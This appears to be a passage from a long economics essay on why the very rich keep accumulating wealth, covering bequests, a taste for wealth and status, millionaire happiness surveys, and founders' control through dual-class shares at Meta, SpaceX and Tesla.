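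Illnesses that lasted months or years reduced the reported estate by 15–20%, and illnesses of days or weeks by about 5–10%. Medical bills are too small to explain the drop. In later surveys, medical and funeral costs over the last two years of life came to at most 4% of the estate for people this rich, compared with an average of 45% in the whole sample. Debts did not rise. Transfers made during life, many of which took effect only at death, were listed on 10% of returns after an instant death and 18% after a long illness. The men were apparently arranging their affairs so that their families would pay less tax.

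The same men could have done this years earlier, and those who died suddenly never got the chance. If they had reduced their estates by 18%, their average tax bill would have fallen from $33,000 to $18,000. Kopczuk concludes that rich people care who gets their money but, while they are alive, care more about keeping it. Wealth was also about 3% higher for each extra year of age, up to 98, although this may partly reflect richer people living longer.

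Other explanations fit too. Some people can't bear to plan for their own death, and some keep their money because they expect their children to visit more often while there is something to inherit. Kopczuk also allows that these men may not have accumulated wealth for their heirs at all, and that once they had to choose, they simply preferred leaving it to their families to paying it in tax. His data are nearly 50 years old, and since 1981 married Americans have been able to leave everything to a spouse tax-free. But Suari-Andreu found a similar drop in Dutch data for people who had been terminally ill for more than ten years, though it was significant only for married men, especially the richest.

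### Inherited fortunes and family firms

Large inheritances have become more common. People whose fortunes began in an earlier generation made up more than a third of the net increase in billionaires that UBS counted for 2026. A year earlier, UBS had reported the largest transfer of wealth between generations it had ever measured, according to the Swiss news site finews.ch (2025).

These figures show where fortunes go, but most of them would look much the same if the owners had never thought about their heirs. Whatever owners have not spent, given away or lost to tax has to go to someone when they die. Fortunes that last for several generations are better evidence, because each set of heirs must also decide not to use them up. The 1995 Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans included at least 11 households descended from Pierre du Pont, who died in 1817. But apparently nobody on the list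 traced their wealth to Robert Morris, reputedly the richest American at the time of the Revolutionary War.

Saving for heirs is most convincing as a motive in family firms. A founder who wants the children to run the company has reason to reinvest the profits and to keep the shares until the children are ready. This would explain why the business owners Poterba studied gave less, and why someone would keep a single risky asset when a mixed portfolio would provide for the children more safely.

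Other founders have limited what their children get. Andrew Carnegie said, "I would as soon leave my son a curse as the almighty dollar," and gave away over 90% of his fortune before he died. In 2010 Warren Buffett promised more than 99% of his fortune to charity. Both men kept accumulating wealth for decades, so enriching their heirs cannot have been their main reason.

### How much is enough for the heirs

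A finite fund can pay for the consumption of every descendant a founder will ever have. Suppose a founder with three children wants each descendant to have $1 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and the number of descendants doubles every 30 years, which is growth of about 2.3% a year. If the fund earns 5% after inflation, it needs to start with $3 million/(0.05 − 0.023), or roughly $110 million. A 40% estate tax on each generation would about triple that amount. A founder with $10 billion could pay the tax and still give every descendant several million dollars a year.

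De Nardi's formula also puts a ceiling on the utility a parent can get from a bequest, because σ is above 1. If the average wage is $60,000, a bequest of $1 billion gives the parent 95% of the maximum utility, and $10 billion gives 98.5%. A founder who cared only about the bequest should want at least a 69% chance of winning before trading a sure $10 billion for a gamble that pays $10 trillion if he wins and $1 billion if he loses. But the ceiling depends on σ, which De Nardi took from studies of ordinary consumption.

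But this founder has very little at stake. Losing the gamble would remove 3.3% of the possible utility from the bequest, and winning would add 1.5%. Almost any other aim that more wealth keeps advancing could outweigh that. A billionaire's devotion to their children is therefore weak evidence of whether they would take the sure offer.

Keeping power in a family can require far more wealth than consumption does. Suppose a founder owns 60% of a company worth $10 billion and wants the heirs to keep the whole stake. With a 40% estate tax, they would need another $4 billion in other assets to pay the bill without selling shares, because the $6 billion stake and those assets would together make a taxable estate of $10 billion. If the company doubles in value, so does the amount they need. Dividing the estate equally also makes control harder to keep. With three children in each generation, the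 27 great-grandchildren would own about 2% of the company each, and they would have to vote together to control it.

The founder in this example has a target, though it rises with the company's value. A founder who wants the family to stay richer than every other family has no target, because the amount needed depends on what the other families own.

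## Wealth wanted for itself and for rank

The mining magnate William Boyce Thompson and the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie each promised himself he would retire once he had a certain amount of wealth. Both kept going, according to a historian quoted in Carroll's *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*. Some people may keep accumulating because they value having wealth, or having more than others, apart from anything it buys.

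### From Weber to a utility function

The German sociologist Max Weber described this attitude in 1905 and called it the spirit of capitalism. He argued that Calvinists treated hard work and thrift as signs that God had chosen them for salvation, so they built businesses and spent little of what they earned. *Wealth and the Capitalist Spirit* (Francis, 2008) quotes Weber describing a duty to increase one's capital "as an end in itself", which seems "absolutely irrational" if the aim is a person's own happiness.

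In the 1990s the economist Heng-fu Zou added this idea to growth models by letting people's utility depend on the capital they hold as well as on what they consume. Such people behave as if they were more patient, so they save more and the economy accumulates capital faster. *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* applies the same approach to households, offering an explanation of why people keep their wealth after retirement and why those with and without children save alike. In Bakshi and Chen's (1996) model of the stock market, investors care about wealth as a source of status, measured either in dollars or against the wealth of their community, and this changes how much risk they will bear.

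### Carroll's model

Carroll's version has a single period, which stands for a whole life. A person spends c and still holds w at the end, and gets utility from both:

c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) + (w + γ)^(1−α)/(1−α).

Here ρ is relative risk aversion over spending, which was γ in earlier formulas, and α is the corresponding parameter for wealth held. Carroll's γ is instead a constant added to wealth, which makes wealth a luxury, much as the 1 in De Nardi's bequest formula does. When α = 1, the second term becomes ln(w + γ).

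The person divides their money so that the last dollar is worth the same spent or held:

1/c^ρ = 1/(w + γ)^α.

Carroll assumes that α is smaller than ρ. With ρ = 2, α = 1 and γ = 0, the condition becomes c² = w, so c = √w. In millions of dollars, this gives:

| Wealth held | Amount spent | Spending as a share of wealth held |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | 10% |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 1% |
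| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 0.1% |

The share of wealth spent falls even though each extra dollar of wealth matters less as wealth grows. When a fortune grows from $100 million to $10 billion, another dollar of wealth becomes worth a hundredth as much to the holder. But if spending also rose a hundredfold, another dollar of spending would be worth only a ten-thousandth as much. The person therefore raises spending only tenfold, which makes another dollar of spending worth a hundredth as much too, and keeps the rest.

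A fortune can therefore grow very large without what Carroll calls "towering and obsessive greed". A mild liking for wealth is enough if it fades more slowly than the liking for spending. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt, then the richest man in the world, said that someone with $200,000 a year was for practical purposes as well off as he was.

The dollar amounts in the table depend on the unit. With money measured in thousands, the same formula would have the holder of $100 million spend about $316,000 instead of $10 million. In any unit, a fortune a hundred times larger goes with spending only ten times larger. Ma and Toda (2025) derive the general rule in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*. In Carroll's notation, spending by the very rich grows in line with w^(α/ρ) when α is below ρ. If they are equal, the share of wealth spent settles at a constant, and if α is larger, the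 taste for wealth stops mattering for the very rich. Ma and Toda's calibrated model also reproduces the high saving rates of wealthy households, which the standard formula does not reproduce well.

A taste for wealth also changes how a person responds to risk. In the example, doubling a large fortune raises spending by only about 41%, so the value of another dollar halves. For someone who cared only about spending, with ρ = 2, it would fall to a quarter. The very rich person in Carroll's model therefore has a relative risk aversion of about 1 over wealth. To give up a sure $10 billion for a gamble that pays either $10 trillion or $1 billion, this person would need a 25% chance of winning, while the person who cared only about spending would need 90%. A founder who needs a 25% chance is still much less willing to gamble than one who would accept a chance of one in a thousand.

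### How well the taste fits American wealth

Francis put Carroll's utility function into a simulated economy. The households start work at 25 with no wealth, face uncertain earnings, retire at 65 and die at 80. She set ρ at 2 and tried two values of α. The table shows her results with γ at $500,000, next to survey data. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all households have equal wealth, to 1, when one household has all of it.

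| | Share of richest 1% | Share of richest 5% | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| American households in 1995 | 34.6% | 55.9% | 0.79 |
| Model with no taste for wealth | 5.5% | 19.2% | 0.45 |
| Model with a strong taste (α = 1) | 13.3% | 35.8% | 0.68 |
| Model with a weaker taste (α = 1.7) | 18.1% | 45.6% | 0.85 |

A weaker taste for wealth produces more inequality. With α = 1, most households above a modest income save heavily, so wealth spreads out among them. When the taste is weaker, at α = 1.7, only the highest earners find holding wealth more attractive than spending it.

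The taste for wealth more than triples the richest 1%'s share, but still leaves it at only about half the real figure. Francis also adjusted γ to match the Gini coefficient, so the overall fit is partly built in, and the model overshoots in the last row. It also leaves out inheritance and business profits, which surely matter for the largest fortunes. De Nardi's model of bequests, with partly inherited earning ability, also gave the richest 1% about 18%. The distribution of wealth therefore can't show whether rich people save for their heirs or because they like being rich.

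The model fits behaviour in old age better. Without the taste for wealth, the richest 1% of simulated 65-year-olds hold about 7 times their normal yearly income, and by 75 they hold only 2 times. With the taste and α = 1, they hold 29 times their income at 65 and 55 times at 75, even though they know they will die at 80 and have no heirs in the model. Real 65-year-olds in the richest 1% held about 30 times their income, and most studies of rich retirees find little sign that they spend down their wealth.

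The value of α affects whether someone would take the founder's gamble. With α = 1.7, someone who cared only about the wealth they held would want about an 80% chance of winning before giving up the sure $10 billion. Francis tried only two values, so her results don't establish what α is, but they show that a concentrated distribution of wealth doesn't require people who would gamble on long odds.

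### Rank and rich lists

Wealth can also matter for the rank it gives a person. The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people pursue wealth largely to match or outdo their neighbours, and that they prove they have it by spending wastefully in public, which he called conspicuous consumption. Robert Frank's *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) treated comparing oneself with others as part of human nature. In Frank's view, people care about their standing within a particular group, so a person with $50 million may feel rich in one town and poor in another.

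Veblen's rich people had to spend to show their wealth because their neighbours couldn't see their bank accounts. Roussanov (2009), in the *Internet Appendix to "Diversification and its Discontents"*, extends a model of status to the case where others can't observe wealth, so people signal it through conspicuous consumption. Published rich lists remove much of the need for this spending. Forbes has ranked the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982, and anyone on the list can be known as a billionaire while living modestly. Spending or giving away a large sum now lowers a person's rank on the list.

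A rich list also gives someone who cares about rank a reason to keep accumulating, because they can fall behind even if their fortune doesn't shrink. The average billionaire's fortune grew by about 10% in the year to UBS's 2026 count. A billionaire who started that year at the average and whose fortune did not grow would have ended it about 9% below the average. Hunt described money as "just a way of keeping score", and for someone who sees it that way, other people's fortunes matter as much as their own.

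Some evidence suggests that people who already have more also want more. In a study by Zhechen Wang, Jolanda Jetten and Nik Steffens (reported by the University of Queensland, 2019), people of higher social class had a greater desire for wealth and status and were more likely to define themselves by what they owned. Later work by the same researchers, summarised by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, found that economic inequality strengthens this desire, partly through comparison with others. The link with class could run in either direction, though. Being rich may lead people to build their identity on money, but people who already do so are also more likely to become rich.

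### Why a general wish for status may reduce inequality

In *The Wealth Distribution and the Demand for Status*, Luo and Young (2009) started with a standard model in which households save because they can't insure themselves against bad luck. When they added a demand for status that depends on wealth, wealth became more equal. The effect was smaller when they made status a luxury, but no version with status had a higher Gini coefficient than the one without it.

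The likely reason is that a taste for wealth gives everybody another reason to save, and diminishing returns make that reason strongest for those with the least. If that taste is logarithmic, another dollar is worth a hundred times as much to a household with $10,000 as to one with $1 million. Poorer households then save more than they otherwise would, and the gap narrows. *Relative Wealth, Status Seeking, and Catching Up* gives conditions under which the poor eventually catch up completely.

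Francis gets a different answer because her γ nearly removes the taste from households with little money. At α = 1.7, lowering γ from $500,000 to $75,000 extends the taste to more households, and the share held by the richest 1% falls from 18.1% to 15.3%. The form of the utility function matters too, since Francis adds the value of wealth to that of consumption while Luo and Young multiply them. *Dynamic Status Effects, Savings, and Income Inequality* (Dioikitopoulos, Turnovsky and Wendner, 2020) also finds that concern for status can raise inequality, in a model where this concern weakens as society gets richer.

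So a wish for status that everyone shares equally poorly explains why a few people own so much. The wish has to be stronger in some people than in others, or take hold only at high levels of wealth. Kaplow (2009), in *Utility from Accumulation*, points out that even an uncommon taste for accumulation would be common among the rich. This is a selection effect, because people who have the taste save more and probably work harder, and so end up richer than others who started in the same position.

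### Does more money still feel better at the top?

The best direct evidence comes from two surveys of millionaires in 17 countries, conducted for a financial institution. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) compares respondents in different wealth bands, controlling for age, sex, marriage, retirement and country.

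The first survey asked 2,129 people with at least $1.5 million how satisfied they were with their lives, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than those with less than $3 million. People with $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied, by 0.15 standard deviations. Above $15 million the difference was 0.10 standard deviations, which could more easily have arisen by chance. Average satisfaction in every band was between 5.79 and 5.97.

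The second survey asked 2,026 people with at least $1 million to rate their happiness from 1 to 10. Only those with $10 million or more were happier than the group with less than $2 million, by 0.16 standard deviations. The groups' average ratings ranged from 7.72 to 8.03. In both surveys, people who had earned their money were slightly happier than those who had inherited it or married into it.

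Donnelly and colleagues also asked the second group how much more wealth would raise their happiness by one point. About 37% said that no increase would, 22% said they would need to double their wealth, and 18% said they would need 50% more. The researchers then asked those who rated themselves 8 or below and thought more money could help how much wealth would bring them to a 10. The most common answer, from 27%, was ten times their current wealth.

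The answers followed the same pattern at every level of wealth. People with $10 million were about as likely as people with $1 million to want twice what they had, although they already had five times the $2 million that would double the poorer group's wealth. This would happen if the value of wealth were logarithmic, so that each doubling was worth the same, or if people raised their target as they got richer. Either way, those who expected doubling their wealth to make them a full point happier were probably too hopeful, because people with at least five times as much were at most about 0.3 points happier.

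*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It compares the life satisfaction of 33,269 Americans across a wide range of incomes with that of two rich groups. On a scale of 1 to 7, people with low incomes averaged just above 4, those earning around $500,000 a year scored above 5, and the rich groups came close to 6. The gap between the rich and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

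This adds less new evidence than it appears to. The larger of the two rich groups is the 2,129 millionaires from Donnelly's first survey, and the other is only 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that billionaires were happier too, but the 49 needed only about $125 million to make the list, so most were probably not billionaires. Killingsworth also compared American workers with millionaires from many countries, using surveys taken decades apart. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, points out that the study does not prove that money causes happiness. Cheerful people may earn more, for instance.

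The two sets of results are compatible. Satisfaction rises a good deal between an ordinary income and the first few million dollars, and then much more slowly. Killingsworth suggested to CBS News that money makes people happier by giving them more control over their lives, and people probably have most of that control long before their first billion. His earlier work with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman found an exception, which is that more money does not seem to help people who are well off but unhappy (Fortune, 2025).

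Rich people also don't seem to use their money to stop working. In *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires*, Smeets, Whillans and colleagues surveyed two groups of Dutch millionaires (863 and 690 people) and found that they worked as much as the general population. The millionaires spent more of their leisure on active pursuits such as exercise and volunteering, which was associated with greater life satisfaction.

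None of these studies can show whether $10 billion feels better than $1 billion, because they put everyone above about $15 million into one group. Even if happiness did not rise with wealth among billionaires, they could still have a taste for wealth. Weber's thrifty businessmen pursued money as a duty, whether or not it made them happy, and utility in Carroll's model describes what people choose, not how they feel.

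### Does a taste for wealth explain anything?

Saying that rich people hold on to money because they enjoy it explains little, since an economist can account for any behaviour by assuming that people like it. Carroll takes this objection seriously and quotes the economist Joan Robinson, who called utility maximisation "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity". He answers that the rich and those who study them describe such a taste in their own words. These descriptions are some evidence, but people often misdescribe their motives, and quotations from famous rich people are not a fair sample.

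A better answer is that the model makes predictions about things it was not built to fit, such as saving. If α is below ρ, the very rich should save a larger share of their income than the well-off. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (2025) cites an estimate that the richest 1% of Americans raised their saving rate from about 43% of disposable income in the 1980s to over 54%, while the rate for everyone else fell. But Norwegian households saved about the same share at almost every level of wealth once price gains were excluded. The paper also offers a rival explanation, in which people's attitudes to risk change over time and they don't value wealth for itself.

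The model makes a sharper prediction about taxes. Suppose the government raised the estate tax from 40% to 80%. With Carroll's parameter values (ρ = 2, α = 1, γ = 1, with money in millions of dollars), someone with $10 billion would increase their lifetime spending by only about $17,000. Someone with $2 million, who would have left about $500,000 at the lower rate, would leave nothing. So if a very high estate tax led billionaires to start spending heavily, this version of the model would be wrong.

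The timing of gifts distinguishes a taste for wealth from a wish to help heirs or charities. In Kaplow's model, people with a stronger taste for holding wealth spend less and give less in every period of their lives, and leave more at death. This fits Poterba's finding that rich families give little during their lifetimes. It would also explain why many American donors wait until death to give to charity, even though only gifts made during life reduce their income tax. Kaplow adds that trusts and private foundations may be popular because donors can still feel that the money is partly theirs.

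Kaplow shows that a taste for wealth could make people either more or less likely to buy annuities. An annuity exchanges a lump sum for an income that lasts until death, so a person who loves wealth might avoid one. But that income also lets those who live long keep more of their other wealth. We therefore can't infer a taste for wealth from Carroll's estimate that the average American household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in annuities, counting pensions and home equity, while the richest 1% held 10%.

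Portfolios provide a test of people's attitudes to risk. Under the standard formula, a person with $10 billion puts the same share of their wealth into risky assets as a person with $1 million. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) explains that this share generally changes with wealth if people value wealth directly, and not only for what it buys. A tax that took the same percentage of everyone's fortune would then change how people invest as well as how much they own. In Francis's model, households that value wealth directly are less averse to risk than otherwise identical households at every income she examines, so they should hold more stocks or keep their money in their own companies.

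Rich Americans do hold riskier portfolios than other people, but risk also makes some people rich. In the earlier example of 1,024 founders whose companies doubled or halved each year, every founder held only a risky company, including the one with $10.2 billion. A cleaner test of whether wealth leads people to take more risk would be to follow people whose wealth jumps for reasons unrelated to their investments, such as an unexpected inheritance.

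These predictions can show that the rich keep saving for some reason other than future spending, but they are much less useful for identifying that reason. Carroll argues that pride in doing a job well, status, power and the hope of founding a great charity would all lead to nearly the same saving as a love of wealth itself. Observers can tell these motives apart only when they lead to different choices.

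### When someone offers a share

An offer to divide future wealth is one such situation. Suppose two founders have $10 billion each. They can settle and each end up with $1 trillion, or they can compete, in which case the winner ends up with $2 trillion and the loser still has $10 billion.

A founder who values the amount of wealth they have, with logarithmic utility, should settle unless their chance of winning is above 87%. A founder who cares only about being richer than the other, and counts a tie as half a victory, should compete at any chance above 50%. A larger settlement would persuade the first founder but not the second, because the two would still be tied even with $100 trillion each.

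Most people who care about rank presumably care about the amount as well. Luo, Nie and Zou (2021), in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality*, give a simple way to combine the two. They replace a person's wealth w with

w − ϑw̄,

where w̄ is average wealth and ϑ (theta) is the weight on the comparison. At ϑ = 0 only the amount matters, and at ϑ = 1 only the distance from the average does.

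In a hypothetical group of ten founders with $10 billion each, one founder can choose between a deal that raises all ten to $1 trillion and a deal that raises only that founder, to $100 billion. At ϑ = 1 the founder prefers the second deal, because the first leaves everyone equal. But the founder gives up the extra $900 billion only if the weight on the comparison is above about 0.92. At a weight of one half, the founder strongly prefers the first deal. The formula values every dollar equally, however. If each additional dollar mattered less to the founder than the one before, the founder would choose the second deal at a lower weight.

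To someone who seeks rank, who gets the larger share can matter more than how large it is. In the contest between two founders, one who cares only about coming first would take 51% of the total over any gamble, and would refuse 49% for even a small chance of winning. If the other founder cares only about the amount, they can end the contest at little cost by giving up the extra 2 percentage points. If both want to be first, no division will satisfy both unless they compare themselves with people outside the deal.

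## Control of the company as the reason to hold on

Shares usually carry votes as well as a claim on profits. A founder might keep a $100 billion fortune without caring much about being rich, because selling the shares would let other people decide what the company does. A founder with this motive would probably care about keeping votes and much less about wealth that carries none.

### Rich or king

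*The founder's dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) explains why most founders can't have both the most money and the most control. A new company needs investors, experienced managers and often cofounders, who want shares or board seats in return. Founders who give up more tend to build more valuable companies, but the board often replaces them with a professional chief executive. Wasserman calls this a choice between being "rich" and being "king". He considers neither better, and *Sometimes it's good to be a sellout* (Lewis, 2011) reports that he thinks founders should decide according to their own motives.

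Lew Cirne gave up control of his first company but kept it at his second. He founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of the five board seats. The board then replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admits that he could not have achieved this himself, but he regretted the early decisions that led to his removal. At his next company, New Relic, he used his own money for as long as he could and kept both the top job and control of the board, even though this slowed the company's growth in value. Once he had money, he may have wanted control more than he wanted additional wealth.

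Cirne's story comes from *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017), which tests the trade-off on 6,130 American startups in technology and life sciences. The data come from an annual survey about executive pay between 2005 and 2012. The median company was about six years old, had 26 employees and had raised $7 million. Wasserman scored founders' control from 0 to 2, with one point if a founder was still chief executive and one if founders and other insiders held more than half the board seats. A founder was still chief executive at 49% of the companies, but insiders controlled the board at only 21%. Founders owned most of the shares at 41%, but majority ownership had almost no connection with either kind of control, presumably because investors in private companies bargain for board seats directly.

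Wasserman measured a company's value by the price investors put on it at its latest funding round, before adding their own money. He reports that each extra point of control lowered this valuation by 17.1% when he followed the same companies over time, and by 22.0% when he compared all of them. Both percentages are slightly too high, because the study estimates that each point lowered the natural logarithm of the valuation by 0.158 and 0.199 respectively. Since e^−0.158 is about 0.854, the first fall is 14.6%, and the same calculation gives 18.0% for the second. By these estimates, a company whose founder held the top job and controlled the board was worth 27% to 33% less than a similar company whose founder did neither.

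The difference was not significant among companies up to two years old. It appeared in the third year and grew as companies aged, which fits Wasserman's view that someone who is good at developing a product is often less good at running the larger company that sells it. The difference was about the same in industries that need a lot of capital and in those that need little.

Founder control may not be what lowers a company's value. Investors and experienced managers prefer promising companies, so a founder whose company is becoming valuable gets more chances to trade control away. A founder whose company looks weak may stay in charge because nobody offers anything for a board seat. Wasserman writes that his tests do not assume the cause runs in one direction. Following the same companies over time removes the effect of lasting differences between them, such as a better original idea. But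 a breakthrough may bring a company a higher price and new directors in the same year.

A lower valuation also need not make the founder poorer if the founder keeps a larger share. A 40% stake in a $70 million company is worth more than a 20% stake in a $100 million one. But in a talk, *Founder's Dilemmas*, Wasserman reported that founders who kept both the top job and control of the board had stakes worth only 52% as much as those of founders who gave up both. Some may have knowingly given up money for control, while others may have wrongly expected to do better without outsiders.

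### How 9% of the shares can carry half the votes

Dual-class share structures, in which some shares carry more votes than others, let a few founders sell most of a company and still control it.

Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of the company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder's share of the votes is

10f / (10f + (1 − f)).

This equals one half when 10f = 1 − f, which gives f = 1/11, or about 9%. In a company with 1,100 shares, for example, the founder's 100 shares carry 1,000 votes, as do the other 1,000 shares. One more share gives the founder a majority. Some founders get 20 votes per share, according to Fortune (2026), so they need only 1/21 of the company, or just under 5%, for half the votes.

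Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta this way. In October 2026, he owned about 13% of the company and held about 61% of the votes (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). The formula gives 60%. When he sells one of his ten-vote shares, it becomes an ordinary one-vote share, so the buyer gets very little of the power he gives up.

Elon Musk has an even larger majority at his rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 3 before the company went public, puts his share of the votes after the listing at 82.4%. A few weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) had put his share of the equity at 42%. The offering still raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Musk therefore did not have to choose between getting rich and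 keeping control, unlike most of the founders in Wasserman's study.

### Musk's request for a quarter of Tesla

Musk had no such protection at Tesla, where he owned about 13% of the shares and each share carries one vote. In September 2025 Tesla's board proposed awarding him stock worth up to $1 trillion. To receive all of it, he would have to raise the company's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet other targets, including putting a million robotaxis into operation. His stake could then rise to nearly 29%.

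On a call with investors in October 2025, Musk, then worth about $455 billion, said that his $1 trillion pay package was about influence. Tesla plans to build humanoid robots in large numbers, and he did not want to create a "robot army" and then lose his job because firms that advise shareholders had recommended voting against him. "It's not like I'm going to go spend the money," he said (Fore, 2025, *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*).

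Musk also said he wanted enough voting power to sway the company's decisions, "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025). He suggested a voting share in the mid-20s. Shareholders approved the pay award on November 6, 2025, with more than 75% of the votes cast.

Musk had a reason to describe the award this way, because asking for influence sounds better than asking for a trillion dollars. But he had already asked for the same thing in early 2024, when he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes and would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. The size of the award also roughly fits that target. If Musk sold 37% of the new shares to pay federal income tax, his stake would be about 23% instead of 29%.

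The award cannot show whether votes alone would have satisfied him, because every Tesla share carries both a vote and a claim on the company's value. The board would have revealed more by offering him extra votes without the money.

### Do founders with secure votes stop wanting shares?

If founders want shares in order to control the company, they should stop asking for new ones once their votes are secure, and be willing to sell or donate any they don't need for a majority.

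Zuckerberg fits part of this description. He takes a salary of $1, and Meta's board gives him no new stock as pay. But he keeps more shares than he needs to control the company. He owns 13% of Meta and would still hold half the votes with about 9%, so he could sell or give away roughly 30% of his stake. Taxes may explain why he doesn't sell more, but they don't explain why he and the three other Californian founders discussed earlier gave away so little of their gains.

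Zuckerberg might be keeping a safety margin, since a founder's majority can shrink even if the founder sells nothing. A founder with 12% of a $100 billion company and ten votes per share has 58% of the votes. If the company sells $50 billion of one-vote shares to outsiders, the founder's stake falls to 8% and the founder loses the majority. The company can raise at most $32 billion before that happens. Meta had a much larger margin and could have raised about $700 billion before Zuckerberg lost his majority, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026).

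Even so, Zuckerberg negotiated for more protection in 2026, when he could face a bill of about $12 billion under California's proposed wealth tax. A committee of independent directors found that he was "not on the verge of losing voting control". By the formula above, selling $12 billion of stock would have reduced his share of the votes by only one or two percentage points. In August the committee offered a dividend of non-voting shares, just large enough to cover his bill and payable only if the tax became law. Zuckerberg wanted a broader deal so that he would not have to negotiate again whenever another government proposed a similar tax. In September he told the committee that he would soon have to start moving his residence out of California.

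Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) describes a plan to give every shareholder one new non-voting share for each share they hold, due to take effect on January 19, 2027. Zuckerberg can immediately sell 20% of his new shares, or about 10% of his economic stake, for any reason and without losing any votes. The agreement limits his sales of the rest. In return, he must normally stay in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. His holding companies approved the plan with 56.1% of the votes, so Meta did not need approval from other shareholders.

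Meta also gives business reasons for the new shares, such as raising capital and paying employees without diluting existing votes. But shareholders sued within days to block the plan, saying that Zuckerberg "has always been fixated with his control" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

The negotiations suggest that Zuckerberg cares a great deal about keeping control, even when the threat to it is remote. They are weaker evidence of whether he also wants the money. If the plan survives the lawsuit, his later choices will be a better guide, because the non-voting shares are worth money but give him no control. If he gives many of them away and keeps his votes, control is the better explanation for his earlier reluctance to part with shares. If he keeps them all, he must have a reason other than control.

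Musk's holdings at SpaceX fit the control explanation worse. Associated Press' *SpaceX's IPO is set to be the biggest ever* (2026) reports that he holds 5.22 billion ten-vote shares, which carry 81.1% of all votes according to the company's filing. These figures imply that he could sell about 3.8 billion of them, worth more than $500 billion at the offering price of $135, and still have a majority. He could not sell so many quickly without pushing down the price, and SpaceX listed only in June 2026, so his still holding them then is weak evidence about his motives.

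SpaceX's January 2026 share award to Musk is stronger evidence. The board granted him another 1 billion shares with ten votes each, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026), which puts his voting power before the listing at 85.1%. He gets the full award only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and founds a large colony on Mars. Fortune (2026) estimates that the shares could then be worth $600 billion or more.

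Musk has 85% of the votes at SpaceX, so he doesn't need more shares to control the company. The award might protect his control if SpaceX issues many new shares in the coming decades, but his majority was already large enough to withstand a lot of dilution. He may want the money, the recognition, or resources for what he hopes to do in space. The SpaceX award also makes his explanation of the Tesla award harder to judge. A wish for influence can explain why he asked for more shares at Tesla, where his position was weak, but he also accepted more at SpaceX, where it was already secure.

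Two men are a small sample, and both are famous partly because they stayed in charge. Founders who stop caring about control can sell their companies and leave, so they rarely end up in public disputes about voting rights.

### A long-term plan or freedom from correction

Defenders of dual-class shares argue that these shares let a founder follow a plan that takes many years to pay off. SpaceX lost $2.6 billion on its operations in 2025, and shareholders who wanted quick profits might have voted to cut its most expensive projects. A founder who controls the votes can outvote them. Meta's independent directors also thought the company needed its founder, and called it "crucial" that Zuckerberg stay close to its managers and AI laboratory.

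Critics answer that the same votes protect a founder who is wrong. Wasserman writes that founders may be too attached to their first ideas or their earliest employees, and that past success may make them overconfident. A board can normally replace a chief executive who has these problems, but at SpaceX only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he owns most of those shares. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this rule "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

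SpaceX's rules also make it hard for other shareholders to object. They need 3% of the shares to submit most kinds of proposal or to sue directors on the company's behalf. A stake that size would have cost about $53 billion at the offering price. CII (2026), a council of pension funds and other large investors, complained that holders of the ten-vote shares would elect 51% of the directors as long as even one such share exists.

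The limits a founder accepts are better evidence of which side is right than the founder's plans, because founders would ask for the same votes whether their plans were good or bad. Someone who mainly needs time to finish a project could agree to extra votes that expire after ten years, or to a rule that lets independent directors remove them in an emergency. Musk said he wanted to remain removable at Tesla, where shareholders had to approve his award. At SpaceX, where he already had most of the votes, the rules let nobody else remove him. He may think the two companies need different rules, but the comparison suggests that his remark about Tesla reflected what shareholders there would accept as much as it reflected a general principle.

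The evidence on performance is also inconclusive. Wasserman found lower valuations where founders kept control, but he studied private companies with a few dozen employees, so his results are weak evidence about whether Meta would be worth more under someone else.

### Control beyond the company

The desire to control one company can be satisfied. A founder with 51% of the votes can elect the board, and going from 61% to 80% adds little besides a larger safety margin. The founder may need more shares to keep control as the company grows and issues new ones, but the company can avoid this by issuing non-voting shares.

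Full control over what happens in the world is harder to get than full control of a company. A founder may hold every vote in a robot company and still have no say over the robots that competitors build. To get that say, the founder could have to buy rivals, build more factories or influence governments, and each step can cost more than the last. The fight over OpenAI and the design of Anthropic's shares both involve this wider control, because the companies' decisions could affect many people outside them.

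Suppose a founder has a secure majority in a company with 10% of the world's robot market. A risky expansion has a 20% chance of raising this to 60% and an 80% chance of bankrupting the company. A founder who only wants to run the company should refuse, because they already run it and would probably lose it. But if they value every percentage point of the market equally, they should accept, because the expansion would raise their expected market share from 10% to 12%.

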